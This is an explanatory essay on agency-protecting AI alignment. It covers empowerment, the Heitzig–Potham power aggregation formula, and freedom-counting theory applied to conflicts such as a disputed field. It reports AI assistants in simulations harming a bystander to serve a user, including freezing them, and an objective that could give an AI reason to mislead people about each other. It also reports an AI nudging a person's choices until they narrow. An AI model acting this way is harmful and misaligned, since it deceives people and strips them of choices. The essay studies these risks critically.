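# How an AI That Protects Human Agency Should Settle Conflicts Between People

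## What would an agency-protecting AI protect, and how do people's choices collide?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as people would want them to. Most proposals would have an AI either carry out the wishes of a particular controller, such as a user, a company or a government, or learn what human beings value and act on that. A smaller group of researchers proposes that AI protect people's agency instead, meaning their effective capacity to form aims, choose among options and bring about what they choose. The basic objective of an agency-protecting AI is to preserve or enlarge that capacity. For example, it would try to keep both farming and dentistry within a person's reach, rather than work out which career would make them better off.

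Protecting agency is fairly simple when only one person is involved. With two people it gets harder, because one person's free choice can close off another's, and an AI that can affect the outcome needs a way to decide what to do. It could weigh each person's measured agency, set equal boundaries around everyone, or use bargaining, voting or fair procedure. It is an open question whether any of these rules can work without a contested view about which interests matter and how much.

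### Why not follow instructions, or learn values?

The case for obedience is mostly practical. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), points out that if an AI follows instructions, its developers don't have to specify human values precisely and in a stable form. But obeying one person gives the AI no reason of its own to care what happens to bystanders, the people it affects but isn't assisting.

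Aligning an AI with human values at large takes into account people other than its user, but someone has to find out what those values are. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, values change over time and between contexts, and different people's values have to be aggregated somehow. The review also raises the possibility that AI agents will alter the values people hold. This last problem seems the most worrying, because an AI whose success depends on how well the world fits what people want can succeed by changing what they want.

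*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) is the most developed recent statement of the agency-protecting alternative. It describes a system that neither knows nor forms beliefs about anyone's actual goals, on the grounds that human goals change and observers can't reliably identify them. The system instead uses a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal and a model of how the world responds to actions. With these it tries to increase people's power, meaning their capability to attain a wide range of goals they might conceivably have. Heitzig and Potham call it a "working hypothesis" that this is enough to make an AI both safe and useful. So far they have supported it with proofs and small stylised models, but not yet with tests on real people. They also describe a middle ground in which the AI starts out ignorant of people's goals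 and gradually learns them, so their approach differs from value learning in degree.

In an earlier conference paper, *Position*, first released in 2023, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2024) go further and argue that serving people's intentions can itself reduce their agency. Under the usual test, an AI is safe if humans would judge its actions consistent with their intentions and goals. The test treats those intentions as independent of the AI, but an AI that somebody consults every day is one of the many influences on what they intend. A person might therefore approve of each step and feel fully in control throughout, even as the range of things they could still choose gets narrower. They conclude that honesty and obedience aren't enough, and that an AI should explicitly evaluate in advance how its actions will affect people's long-term agency.

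The 2023 version came with toy simulations. A simulated person chose repeatedly among four actions that gave equal reward in the long run, while the value of each action drifted at random. At each step, a simulated AI identified the best action and nudged its value upward. In one run, the nudge had only 1/200 of the force of the random drift. Over 10,000 steps, the person's choices narrowed to a single action. Average reward rose, so the AI did well by the usual measure, and it knew the person's values perfectly and had no hidden aims. The simulation shows that a tiny steady bias can outweigh a much larger random one, but it assumes the nudge, so it leaves open whether real assistants exert such a bias. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, comes closer to answering that question. In one test, a simulated user declares a very odd value, such as a fondness for palindromes,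 and faces a decision in which honouring it means giving up money or some other conventional benefit. The evaluators check whether the assistant goes along with the odd value or steers the user back towards the conventional benefit.

One objection is that people value their own agency, so an AI that had really learned human values would protect it anyway, making the proposal just one part of value learning. Mitelut and colleagues reply that an AI that treats agency as one value among many will trade it away whenever other values outweigh it, and each small trade will look reasonable. In 2023 they wrote that agency needs to be separated from other values and given precedence in advance. By 2024 they had softened this to "may need to be separated", which is easier to defend.

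### Agency, autonomy, freedom and power

This literature uses several related terms that differ in meaning. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a bundle of capacities that come in degrees: representing one's surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning and learning. They add autonomy as a further dimension, the ability to exercise the others without external control. When applied to people, autonomy has a more demanding sense, which is governing one's own life by aims formed without manipulation or coercion.

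Negative freedom is the absence of interference by other people, regardless of what one is able to achieve. Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, contrasted it with positive freedom, which is roughly the ability to take the options open to one and be master of one's life. For example, Cato Unbound's *Conceptions of Freedom* (2010) explains that a person has freedom of property in the negative sense if others may not take or interfere with what she owns. She has it in the positive sense only if she owns something.

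The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* offers a case in which negative freedom, power, autonomy and agency differ. A driver addicted to cigarettes crosses town, desperate to reach the tobacconist before it closes. The driver has complete negative freedom, because nobody is blocking the way or forcing them to go anywhere. They also have considerable power, at least in the everyday sense, since they could drive to any address in town. But their autonomy is in doubt, because the craving determines where they go. Their agency is somewhere in between, because they can bring about what they choose, but their capacity to form aims and choose among them has suffered. If the car then got a flat tyre, the driver would lose most of their power to get anywhere, but their negative freedom would be unchanged because nobody had interfered.

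An AI that protects negative freedom would leave the driver alone, and one that protects power would keep the tyres sound. One that protects autonomy might do something about the craving, possibly over the driver's objections. Berlin warned that people have historically used the idea of positive freedom to control and repress others. Protecting power could also reduce autonomy. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might cause people to hold false beliefs about how others will behave, in situations where true beliefs would lead everyone to a worse result. This deception would give each person more power to attain their goals but, on most accounts, less autonomy. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe and the AI's own model of human behaviour.

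### A house on a field

*Optimizing for Agency?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI that gives every being a domain of agency, which extends until it meets somebody else's. Inside their domain, people get what they ask for. If a hungry person requests a burrito, a drone delivers one. If somebody walking across a field decides there should be a house there, the AI's construction robots start building it. But someone else might want the field to remain a field.

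In the post, the AI tries to preserve both people's agency and may not manipulate either of them, since that would reduce their agency. The two people negotiate. Perhaps one person builds the house somewhere else, or builds it on the field and the other person receives some land. In general, the AI helps people do whatever they want but prevents them from reducing the agency of others.

This would often work if the AI were good at finding similar plots, since plenty of people who want a house would be happy to build half a mile away. But according to the post, both parties leave the negotiation with their agency "still maximized", and that can't be literally true when both care about this particular field and one wants it built on while the other wants it empty. The principle against reducing other people's agency doesn't help either, because the house takes away the neighbour's open field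 and a ban on the house takes away the builder's project. Giving the neighbour land elsewhere replaces one set of options with another, and the AI would need a measure of agency to tell whether the replacement is big enough.

The largest gap is that the post doesn't specify what happens if the two can't agree. Negotiators accept a deal when it beats what they'd get without one, a fallback that bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. The post also leaves out who owns the field, who has been using it and whether anybody else in the area has a say. It does include one drastic way out, in which everyone might live in their own simulation, with the house in one copy of the field but not the other. This removes the conflict only for people who'll accept a copy, and the author worries that the inhabitants would become extremely self-centred.

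More formal work hasn't closed the gap. The 2023 version of Mitelut's argument included a penalty for any action that reduces any affected person's ability to pursue a goal, and allowed the penalty to be infinite. In the field example, an infinite penalty would forbid the AI both to build the house and to rule it out. Heitzig and Potham aggregate power across people, with extra weight on those who have least. But they say they did not investigate people's capability to influence other people's power, and the quarrel over the field is a case of such influence.

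### Four kinds of conflict

The field is a case of rival use, where two people want to do incompatible things with one object. The natural remedy is to divide the object. Heitzig and Potham find that their system would generally split a resource equally between two people, provided that power doesn't rise too steeply with the amount each person holds. Division works well for money, but half a house is no use to the builder, and a meadow with a house in the middle may be no use to the neighbour.

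A conflict over influence on another person's mind is different because nobody has to touch the field. Suppose the builder spends six months sending the neighbour targeted messages until the neighbour stops caring about meadows. The neighbour can still object, and so has lost no option in the ordinary sense, but no longer wants to. If the messages were honest arguments, this is persuasion, and stopping it would take away the builder's freedom to speak. If they exploited the neighbour's loneliness, it looks more like manipulation. An AI that counts only the actions open to each person will treat the two cases the same.

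When people regret a binding commitment, their present choice conflicts with their past one. Suppose the neighbour took money five years ago for promising never to oppose building on the field, and now regrets it. Enforcing the promise restricts the neighbour today, but refusing to enforce it means the neighbour could never really make a binding promise, and it lets down a builder who relied on one. *Optimizing for Agency?* is sympathetic to letting people reduce their own agency, by sleeping or even by dying, because forbidding this would also reduce their agency. Heitzig and Potham's system asks for confirmation before obeying some commands, because a command may be a slip and carrying it out may be irreversible. In one of their worked examples, with a person who errs 10% of the time and discounts the future slightly, the best policy is to ask once and then obey. This catches slips but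 doesn't do much about a sincere change of heart five years later.

Finally, some decisions have to be shared. Suppose the field belongs to a village of two hundred people. Everyone will get the same outcome, and no villager could have brought it about alone. If the AI chooses how to use the field, it takes away the villagers' ability to decide together, even if it chooses better than they would have and leaves each of them with more options than before. A measure that adds up individual power, as Heitzig and Potham's does, can miss this loss. They mention in a note that one could also count what groups can achieve collectively.

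Real disputes mix these. The village might vote after a dishonest campaign, on land that an earlier council had promised to keep open.

### Standing aside also affects the result

A weak AI that is in doubt may be able to simply stay out of a conflict. A passer-by who can't stop a digger, and whom nobody expects to try, doesn't affect who gets the field. But an AI that could easily stop the digger, or easily supply one, can't simply stay out, because what each party can get without the other's agreement depends on what the AI will do.

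The AI's inaction can favour either side, depending on whether the builder needs its help. In the post, the builder relies on the AI's robots, so if the AI does nothing, the field stays open and the neighbour wins. If the builder owned a digger, the house would go up unless the AI intervened.

It also changes the terms of any bargain. Suppose the builder would pay up to 100 to have the house on this spot, and the neighbour would accept 60 to give up the open field. If the AI blocks construction until the neighbour consents, the builder has to buy that consent for between 60 and 100. If the AI doesn't intervene and the builder can build, the neighbour would have to offer at least 100 to stop the work, which isn't worth it to someone who values the field at 60. Each person's wishes are the same in both cases, and the house gets built either way, but the neighbour is paid only if the AI requires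 their consent.

The mathematics in Heitzig and Potham reflects this. They define a person's capability to reach a goal as a discounted probability of reaching it, given everyone's behaviour, including the AI's own policy. Leaving people alone is one such policy, so the neighbour's power depends on what the AI would do if the digger arrived. They also prove, for a simplified case with one perfectly rational person, that the AI does at least as well by committing in advance to a known course of action, since people can plan better when they know how it will respond. A settled policy of staying out would help the builder and the neighbour plan, but it would still favour one of them.

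Failing to stop a digger may still be morally less bad than driving one. Many people think doing harm is morally different from allowing it, and proposals for a "night-watchman" AI that only prevents force seem to depend on some such difference. But that difference is a moral claim that needs an argument. Pointing out that the AI did nothing isn't enough, because an AI that could have acted influences who ends up with the field even when it doesn't act.

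## Can an AI measure each person's agency and weigh one against another?

To weigh the builder's agency against the neighbour's, an AI has to put a number on each. Researchers have most often used empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions influence the later states of its environment, and the AI can estimate it without knowing what anyone wants.

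### Empowerment

The definition comes from information theory. Suppose an observer has to guess where a person will be in a minute's time. If learning what the person has just done makes the guess much easier, then the person's actions have a lot of influence on the result. Mutual information expresses the improvement in bits:

mutual information = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log2 [p(s|a) / p(s)]

The sum runs over every action a and every later state s. Here p(s|a) is the probability of the state after that action, and p(s) is its overall probability. Someone who picks at random among four doors to four different rooms has 2 bits, because the choice of door determines which room they end up in. If all four doors open onto the same corridor, they have 0 bits. They also have 0 bits if the doors lead to different rooms but a guard then moves the person to a room chosen at random.

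The 2005 measure is the highest mutual information a person could produce by any way of choosing actions. Many later experiments instead use the mutual information that the person's actual behaviour produces, which is easier to estimate.

Even so, empowerment is hard to calculate in large environments, and most experiments have used very small ones. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to avoid this difficulty by treating empowerment as the number of skills an agent can carry out from where it is. The paper's agents learned, among other things, to build a house in the computer game Crafter. But they were increasing their own empowerment, so the paper doesn't address how to weigh the empowerment of several people.

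Mutual information can also stay the same when a person loses practical control. Suppose somebody rewires the buttons in a lift overnight. Each button still leads to exactly one floor, so the mutual information between buttons and floors hasn't changed, but a person who relies on the old labels keeps getting out at the wrong floor. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the formal point that a relabelling can leave mutual information unchanged and still cut a decoder's success rate to zero.

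### Helping one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves only its user. In the simulation, a user and a bystander move around a 5×5 grid with walls and boxes. Each follows a planned path to a goal square, scores a point on reaching it, and then gets a new goal somewhere else. The assistant can move the boxes and learns by trial and error.

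The researchers trained the assistant on one of two objectives. The first rewarded it according to the user's empowerment over the next three steps. The second, which they call goal inference, had it infer which square the user wanted to reach and rewarded it for helping the user get there. Neither objective included the bystander. After training, the researchers estimated the bystander's empowerment and counted the bystander as disempowered if this was lower than it would have been alongside an assistant that acted at random.

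They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander. The standard errors are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
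| Move any box, without taking up a square itself | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could easily be chance for the first two assistants, but it's far too large for that for the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way, and freezing the bystander removed the noise. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander would move at random. It had already allowed for this movement, so it gained little by stopping it. This protection is fragile because it comes from a modelling assumption and could disappear if somebody improved the model.

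In one of the worst layouts, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant arranged the boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. In a third, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user had no reason to go to that corner.

Whether the trapped bystander counts as disempowered depends on what the trained assistant is compared with. The researchers compared it with an assistant that acts at random. That assistant will probably shift the box sooner or later, so leaving the box in place counts as disempowerment. It wouldn't have counted if they had used an assistant that never moved. The researchers call their random assistant a "no assistance" reference, but it does assist the bystander, though clumsily, when it happens to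 shift the box.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment happens. Suppose some of the assistant's actions raise the user's empowerment while lowering the bystander's by at least a certain amount. If the assistant chooses such actions often enough, compared with the reference assistant, that the losses outweigh the bystander's other gains, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. This follows almost directly from adding up the gains and losses. The experiments show that assistants with no hostile aim often do choose such actions.

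The percentages themselves are weak evidence about real assistants. The program that generated the layouts put boxes next to the user at the start so that there would be something to help with. The estimate of empowerment is also narrower than the definition. It simulates each possible first move, followed by two more steps in which everybody moves at random, and records only where the person is standing at the end, so a bystander who could change a great deal about the world without moving would score very low.

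The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. In a separate test on 110 layouts, the researchers trained an assistant to maximise the equally weighted sum of the two people's empowerment. These layouts included a key that people had to pick up before their goal counted. In 106 of them, the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, bystanders earned significantly more reward and users significantly less.

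Users predictably lost something, since the first assistant had been getting some of its results at the bystander's expense. How much they should lose is harder to settle. Yang and colleagues used equal weights but say there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize". They add that the joint assistant has to know what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

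A plain sum also ignores how power is distributed. Suppose one way of using the field leaves the builder with 5 bits and the neighbour with 1, and another leaves each of them with 2. The totals are 6 and 4, so an assistant that maximises the sum chooses the first, even though the neighbour has hardly any choice left.

### From goals to bits of power

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham set out an objective that starts from the goals people can attain instead of the states they influence. They build it up in stages and avoid a plain sum across people.

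The first stage is a person's capability, C, to attain one particular goal. A goal is any set of states of the world, such as all the states in which there's a house on the field. C is 1 if the goal already holds, and 0 if the world has come to a final state in which it doesn't. Otherwise:

C now = γ × the expected value of C at the next step

Here γ is a discount factor a little below 1. If γ is 0.99, a goal the person is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of about 0.90, and a goal with a 50% chance of being reached at that point has a C of about 0.45. The expected value accounts for everyone's behaviour, including the AI's, and averages other people's behaviour over all the goals they might have. Heitzig and Potham say their axioms allow other formulas at this stage, and that they chose the simplest for practical reasons.

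The second stage combines all the goals the person might conceivably have into individual power, I:

I = log2 Σ C^ζ

Without discounting, someone who can secure any one of k separate goals has log2 k bits of power, so two goals give 1 bit, four give 2 bits and thirty-two give 5 bits. The exponent ζ has to be above 1, which favours reliable choices, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of possible outcomes. Each of the four outcomes is a goal with a C of ½, so the squares add up to 1 and the person has 0 bits. A choice between two certain outcomes would give them 1 bit.

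This measure handles the rewired lift better than empowerment. If the AI's model includes the fact that people go by the old labels, C falls for every floor they now fail to reach. Heitzig and Potham prove that I is at least as high as empowerment for a fully rational person facing a single choice, with ζ set to 1 and each outcome counted as a goal. This need not hold for people who make mistakes. An AI maximising empowerment would offer them as many options as possible, but under the new measure a very long menu can reduce their power because it makes them less likely to pick what they wanted.

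Another advantage is that C runs from 0 to 1 for everybody. Utility has no natural scale, and in theory a person with unlimited appetites could outweigh everyone else. Heitzig and Potham point out that their measure avoids this problem. But measuring two people in the same unit doesn't show that a bit is worth the same to both. The number of bits also depends on which goals are listed and how finely the list divides them.

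### Combining different people's power

In the next stage, the AI combines everybody's individual power into an aggregate, P:

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum now runs over people. Each person contributes a penalty for having little power, 2^(−ξI), and P is higher when the total penalty is lower. The positive number ξ (xi) controls how quickly the penalty shrinks as a person gains power. When ξ is 1, the penalty is one divided by the effective number of goals the person can secure. Someone with no choice contributes 1, someone with two goals contributes ½ and someone with thirty-two contributes 1/32. Giving more power to a person who already has plenty therefore reduces the total penalty very little.

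Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, of which three matter most for conflicts between people. Anonymity means that P stays the same if two people swap levels of power. Inequality aversion, which economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle, means that P rises whenever power passes from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. The limited trade-off axiom requires that, when two people are equally powerful, some losses to one are too large for any gain to the other to offset.

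In rough outline, the proof first uses anonymity and a few standard conditions to show that P comes from a sum with one term for each person. Under another axiom, the ranking of situations doesn't change if all goals become harder to attain by the same factor. Only three kinds of term satisfy that axiom: one that grows exponentially with a person's bits, one that grows in proportion to them, and the shrinking penalty above. The second kind gives the plain sum that Yang and colleagues tried. Either inequality aversion or limited trade-off rules out the first two.

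A supporter of the plain sum will probably reject an earlier axiom, which Heitzig and Potham call disempowerment focus. It says that adding an all-powerful person to the population shouldn't change P. A plain sum can't satisfy this, because the newcomer's power would outweigh everyone else's. Supporters of the sum have no reason to accept the axiom, so the proof won't persuade them. The proof is more useful for showing people who already worry about the powerless which formula they should use.

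### Protecting the last choice

Corollary 4.1 of the August 2026 paper describes how far the formula protects a person with very little power. If several people have 1 bit of power each and one of them drops to 0, no increase in the power of k others, however large, can make up for the loss, provided k is at most 2^ξ − 1.

When ξ is 1, this protects one person against one other person. Their penalties start at ½ each, for a total of 1. If one of them loses their only choice, that person's penalty alone rises to 1. The other person's penalty stays above 0 however powerful they become, so the total rises above 1 and P falls.

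The protection weakens quickly as more people benefit. Three people with 1 bit each have a total penalty of 1.5. If one of them drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3, the total falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, so the AI would count this as an improvement. If each person in the village of two hundred that owns the field has 1 bit, removing one villager's last choice increases P as long as each of the others gains slightly more than 0.007 bits, which is like going from 2 options to 2.01. Preventing that would require a ξ of about 7.6, and protecting one person against the rest of the world's population would require about 33. At values like these, P depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

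The formula also gives no special protection to a person's last remaining choice. With ξ at 1, the same arithmetic rules out any trade between two equally powerful people in which one loses a whole bit. Someone who goes from 1,024 goals to 512 is protected as much as someone who goes from two goals to one.

Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme. They defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, citing work by the economists Pattanaik and Suzumura. Roughly, the idea is that everyone should have some small area in which their own choice stands. But an amount of power represents such an area poorly, because a right usually protects particular choices, such as whom to marry, and doesn't lapse just because 199 other people would each gain a little.

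### Five bits and one, or two each?

The choice between 5 bits and 1 bit, or 2 bits each, shows how much depends on ξ.

| | 5 bits and 1 bit | 2 bits each | Which has the higher P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 1 | penalties 0.031 + 0.5 = 0.531, so P = 0.91 | penalties 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so P = 1 | 2 bits each |
| ξ = 0.1 | penalties 0.707 + 0.933 = 1.640, so P = −0.71 | penalties 0.871 + 0.871 = 1.741, so P = −0.80 | 5 bits and 1 bit |

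The ranking flips when ξ is about 0.88. Both rows satisfy all the axioms, which require only that ξ be above zero. Inequality aversion doesn't decide the matter because the stronger person would lose 3 bits for the weaker one to gain 1, and people would disagree about whether that is worth it.

The limited trade-off axiom doesn't decide it either. It requires that there be some loss that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for, and the formula puts that loss at 1/ξ bits. If ξ is 1, the loss is 1 bit, or half of one's goals. If ξ is 0.1, the loss is 10 bits, which leaves a person with about a thousandth of what they had.

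So ξ is an ethical choice, and Heitzig and Potham list it among the "normative parameters" of their objective. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), they set ξ to 1 because this would discourage an AI from taking away a person's last binary choice. They started with a moral judgement and picked the number to fit it. I think this has some merit, because people can see the number and argue about it, which is harder when the same judgement is hidden in a trained model.

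The later stages involve further choices of this kind. To get from P to a long-term objective, the AI combines values of P over time and across uncertain futures, which requires a discount rate, a parameter for how much it favours steady power over time and another for how much it avoids uncertainty. The order of the steps matters too. Suppose the builder and the neighbour take turns with the field, so that one has 5 bits and the other 1 this month, and they swap next month. Over a year they do equally well, but the AI counts an inequality every month because it combines people's power month by month. Heitzig and Potham also give a version that works out each person's lifetime power first. They prefer combining across people first, mostly for practical reasons, and note that philosophers of welfare tend to favour lifetimes.

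Oddly, the formula also lowers P for every extra person, even one who is doing well. With ξ at 1, one person with 5 bits gives a P of 5, but two people with 5 bits each give a P of 4. If newborns joined the sum, an AI maximising P would have a reason to discourage people from having children. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings, but they don't try to solve them.

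### A thief and an owner

Suppose a thief has taken somebody's van. Before the theft, the owner had 3 bits of power and the thief had 1. Now they have 2 each, and the AI could easily return the van and restore the 3 and 1. With ξ at 1, returning it would increase the total penalty from ½ to ⅝, so P would fall and the AI would leave the van with the thief. Changing ξ doesn't help, because P is higher at 2 and 2 than at 3 and 1 for any positive value. Before the theft, an AI judging by P alone would have had a reason to help the thief.

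Now suppose the second person had bought the van from the owner at a fair price, and each again ended up with 2 bits. P would be the same, because it depends only on how much power each person has at the time, not on how they got it.

The best reply is that if the AI tolerates theft, people will buy locks, stop lending things and put off buying vans, and in the long run everybody will be able to do less. Heitzig and Potham's AI maximises long-term power, and they expect it to follow social norms that help people attain their goals. A norm against stealing is a good candidate, but they haven't analysed this formally. The reply also makes the owner's claim depend on side effects. If the theft stays secret and nobody changes their behaviour, there's nothing left to count in the owner's favour. Recording the theft in the AI's model of the world wouldn't help, because the record would affect P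 only if it changed what somebody could attain.

Some people won't see this as a flaw, and would gladly let a destitute thief keep the van if its owner had ten. But ignoring how people acquired their power is itself a contested ethical position, which property law mostly rejects. An AI could give more weight to people's power over things they're entitled to, but it would then need a separate theory of entitlement.

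### Power over other people

People can also have power over others without using it. A landlord might be able to evict a tenant at any time but choose to do so under only one in a hundred of the landlord's possible goals. Because the AI averages over those goals, the tenant's chance of attaining anything that requires the flat falls by about 1%. Even if all the tenant's goals require the flat, the tenant loses only about 0.03 bits. Yet the tenant may spend years being careful not to annoy the landlord. A good model of the tenant's behaviour might capture some of that caution, but nothing in P directly measures the landlord's power over the tenant.

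Heitzig and Potham say this kind of influence needs further study, combining game theory with empirical work on how people behave. They expect their AI's aversion to inequality to make it reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others, but this is also a hypothesis.

A related problem, mentioned earlier, is that the AI may have an incentive to mislead people about each other. Suppose two fishing crews each keep to a quota as long as they believe the other does, and one of them occasionally cheats. If the AI tells the truth, both crews abandon the quota and the fish run out. If it hides the cheating, the fish last and both crews can attain more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase aggregate power. That seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, because an AI that is supposed to protect agency would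 be keeping the honest crew from deciding what to do about the cheating.

No experiment has yet tested how the formula weighs one person against another. The only simulation in the 2025 paper involved a robot and a single human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. This is encouraging, but testing the weighing requires at least two humans. The August 2026 paper mentions a planned companion paper with empirical tests, which doesn't seem to have appeared yet. A natural first step would be to run the objective in Yang and colleagues' grid with several values of ξ and measure how much the bystander gains and the user loses.

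Someone other than the AI would also have to check its measurements. Heitzig and Potham warn that the AI's model of the world, or its list of possible goals, could contain convenient errors that lead to "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave. They call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the system fail.

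## Does counting options already assume which options matter?

An AI's list of possible goals can be free of errors and still favour one side, because somebody has to decide what counts as a separate goal and whether all goals count equally. Economists and philosophers ran into this problem when they tried to work out which of two people has more freedom of choice.

### Why three mild axioms lead to counting

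Economists often describe a person's freedom of choice by an opportunity set, the set of options the person can choose from. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, takes a finite list of options as given and asks when one set drawn from it offers at least as much freedom as another. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that only one ranking satisfies three plausible axioms. In that ranking, the set with more options always offers more freedom, a principle they called "naive".

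Under the first axiom, everyone who has only one option has the same amount of freedom, whether that option is to build a house on the field or to plant an orchard there. Under the second, two options give more freedom than either of them alone. Under the third, adding the same new option to two sets of options doesn't change which set offers more freedom.

The field example shows how the proof works. Suppose one person can choose between a house and a pond, and another between an orchard and a car park. By the first axiom, house alone ties with orchard alone. Adding the pond to both sides gives a tie between house-or-pond and orchard-or-pond. Pond alone also ties with car park alone, and adding the orchard to both sides gives a tie between orchard-or-pond and orchard-or-car-park. So the two people have equal freedom. The same steps work for larger sets, and the second and third axioms together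 guarantee that an extra option always increases freedom, so the ranking depends only on the number of options.

The theorem has a consequence few people would accept when options are nearly identical. If one person can build a white house or a cream house, and another can build a white house or plant an orchard, the theorem implies that they have equal freedom. The problem probably lies in the third axiom. A cream house and an orchard may well give equal freedom when each is the only option, but adding the orchard to the option of a white house increases freedom far more than adding the cream house does.

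One response is to measure variety. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compares counting options with a criterion based on the range they cover, then looks for ways to settle conflicts between the two. Measuring variety deals with the cream house if somebody has already decided that colour is a small difference and land use a large one. A family whose religion requires a white house would disagree that colour is a small difference.

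Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, defends counting against this kind of repair. He argues that liberals who want to stay neutral about value should keep a pure counting component in their rankings. He also considers the more basic objection that nobody can divide opportunities into countable units without already having a view of what matters. The 1990 theorem can't resolve that objection because it takes the list of options as given.

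Heitzig and Potham are close to Pattanaik and Xu here. When every goal is either certain or out of reach, their measure of individual power ranks people purely by how many goals they can secure. Their neutrality axiom makes a person's power depend only on how attainable the goals on the list are, not on which goals they are. If a person lost the ability to worship but gained the ability to count the blades of grass on their lawn, their power would be unchanged.

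### Traffic lights and religion

Charles Taylor's 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* contains the best-known attack on counting. Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had very few traffic lights. A Londoner might have to stop at a dozen red lights a day, while many people worship once a week or never. If freedom depended on the number of acts prevented, Albania might count as the freer country.

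Taylor thought this was absurd, because religion is central to how many people understand their lives, while waiting at a junction matters to hardly anyone. He concluded that people who compare amounts of freedom already rely on a view about which purposes are significant.

*Responding to Zwolinski on Freedom*, an exchange about libertarian ideas of liberty, contains one possible reply. People can tell that one thing is bigger than another without measuring either, and we know that Albanians had less liberty. This is true, but it does little to defend counting, because our confidence about Albania might come from the judgements of importance that counting was supposed to avoid.

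The economist Amartya Sen objected to Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom on similar grounds. A person forced to live as she would have chosen anyway seems to lose less freedom than one forced to live in a way she hates. Sen also found it odd that three options a person considers dreadful should give her as much freedom as three she considers excellent. His capability approach assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be, and gives weight to what they have reason to value. Heitzig and Potham name this approach as an inspiration, but their neutrality axiom leaves out whether people have reason to value their options.

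Sen's wording matters because having reason to value something is different from wanting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem of the contented slave, who would count as perfectly free if freedom meant being able to do what one wants. Weighting options by people's current wants would also give an AI a reason to change those wants. Defenders of negative freedom have usually avoided this by holding that a person's desire to do something is irrelevant to whether he is free to do it, as Carter and Kramer (2008) put it in *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*.

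Weighting by reasons also avoids the problem, but someone has to say what people have reason to value. Sen declined to draw up a fixed list and left much of that decision to public discussion. This is sensible for a society that has years to argue, but less helpful to an AI that has to decide this afternoon whether the digger may start.

### The case for counting anyway

The philosopher Ian Carter gave the fullest defence of measuring freedom without ranking options by value, in his book *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He claims that freedom has value that can't be reduced to the value of the particular things a person is free to do, though he doesn't deny that some freedoms matter more than others. Similarly, money is worth having even for someone who doesn't yet know what to spend it on.

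The main argument is that we don't know for certain which options are worth having. If we did, we could keep those and discard the rest at no loss. But people's aims change as they get older, and societies often discover the value of something only after a few eccentrics have tried it. An AI that weighted options by respectable opinion in 1850 would have put very little weight on a woman's option to practise law. This argument suits an AI like Heitzig and Potham's particularly well, because they designed it to act without knowing what anyone wants.

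Not knowing which options matter is a good reason to give some weight to those that look worthless, since we may be wrong about them, but it doesn't justify weighting all options equally. Nobody expects the difference between white and cream paint to turn out as important as the difference between a house and an orchard.

Carter would measure options physically. He treats an action as a movement of matter through a region of space and time, divides space and time into equal units, and counts the combinations of actions a person could perform. People who disagree about religion or the good life can then use the same measure and get the same result.

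Counting combinations also gives Carter a good answer to Taylor. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, a law against doing something usually leaves people able to do it, but stops them from combining it with later actions that the punishment prevents. Suppose someone has a yes-or-no choice on each of ten days, which gives 1,024 possible sequences. If the first choice is whether to pray in public, and the penalty is prison for the other nine days with no further choices, there are 512 sequences without the prayer and only one with it, so the total drops to 513. If the first choice is instead whether to run a red light, and the penalty removes only the second day's choice, 768 sequences remain. The ban on prayer is therefore a much more serious restriction by this count, and we can reach that result without assuming that prayer is important.

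Counting combinations of options also helps with the case of the landlord who could evict a tenant at any moment. The tenant can stay in the flat and can quarrel with the landlord, but can't rely on doing both.

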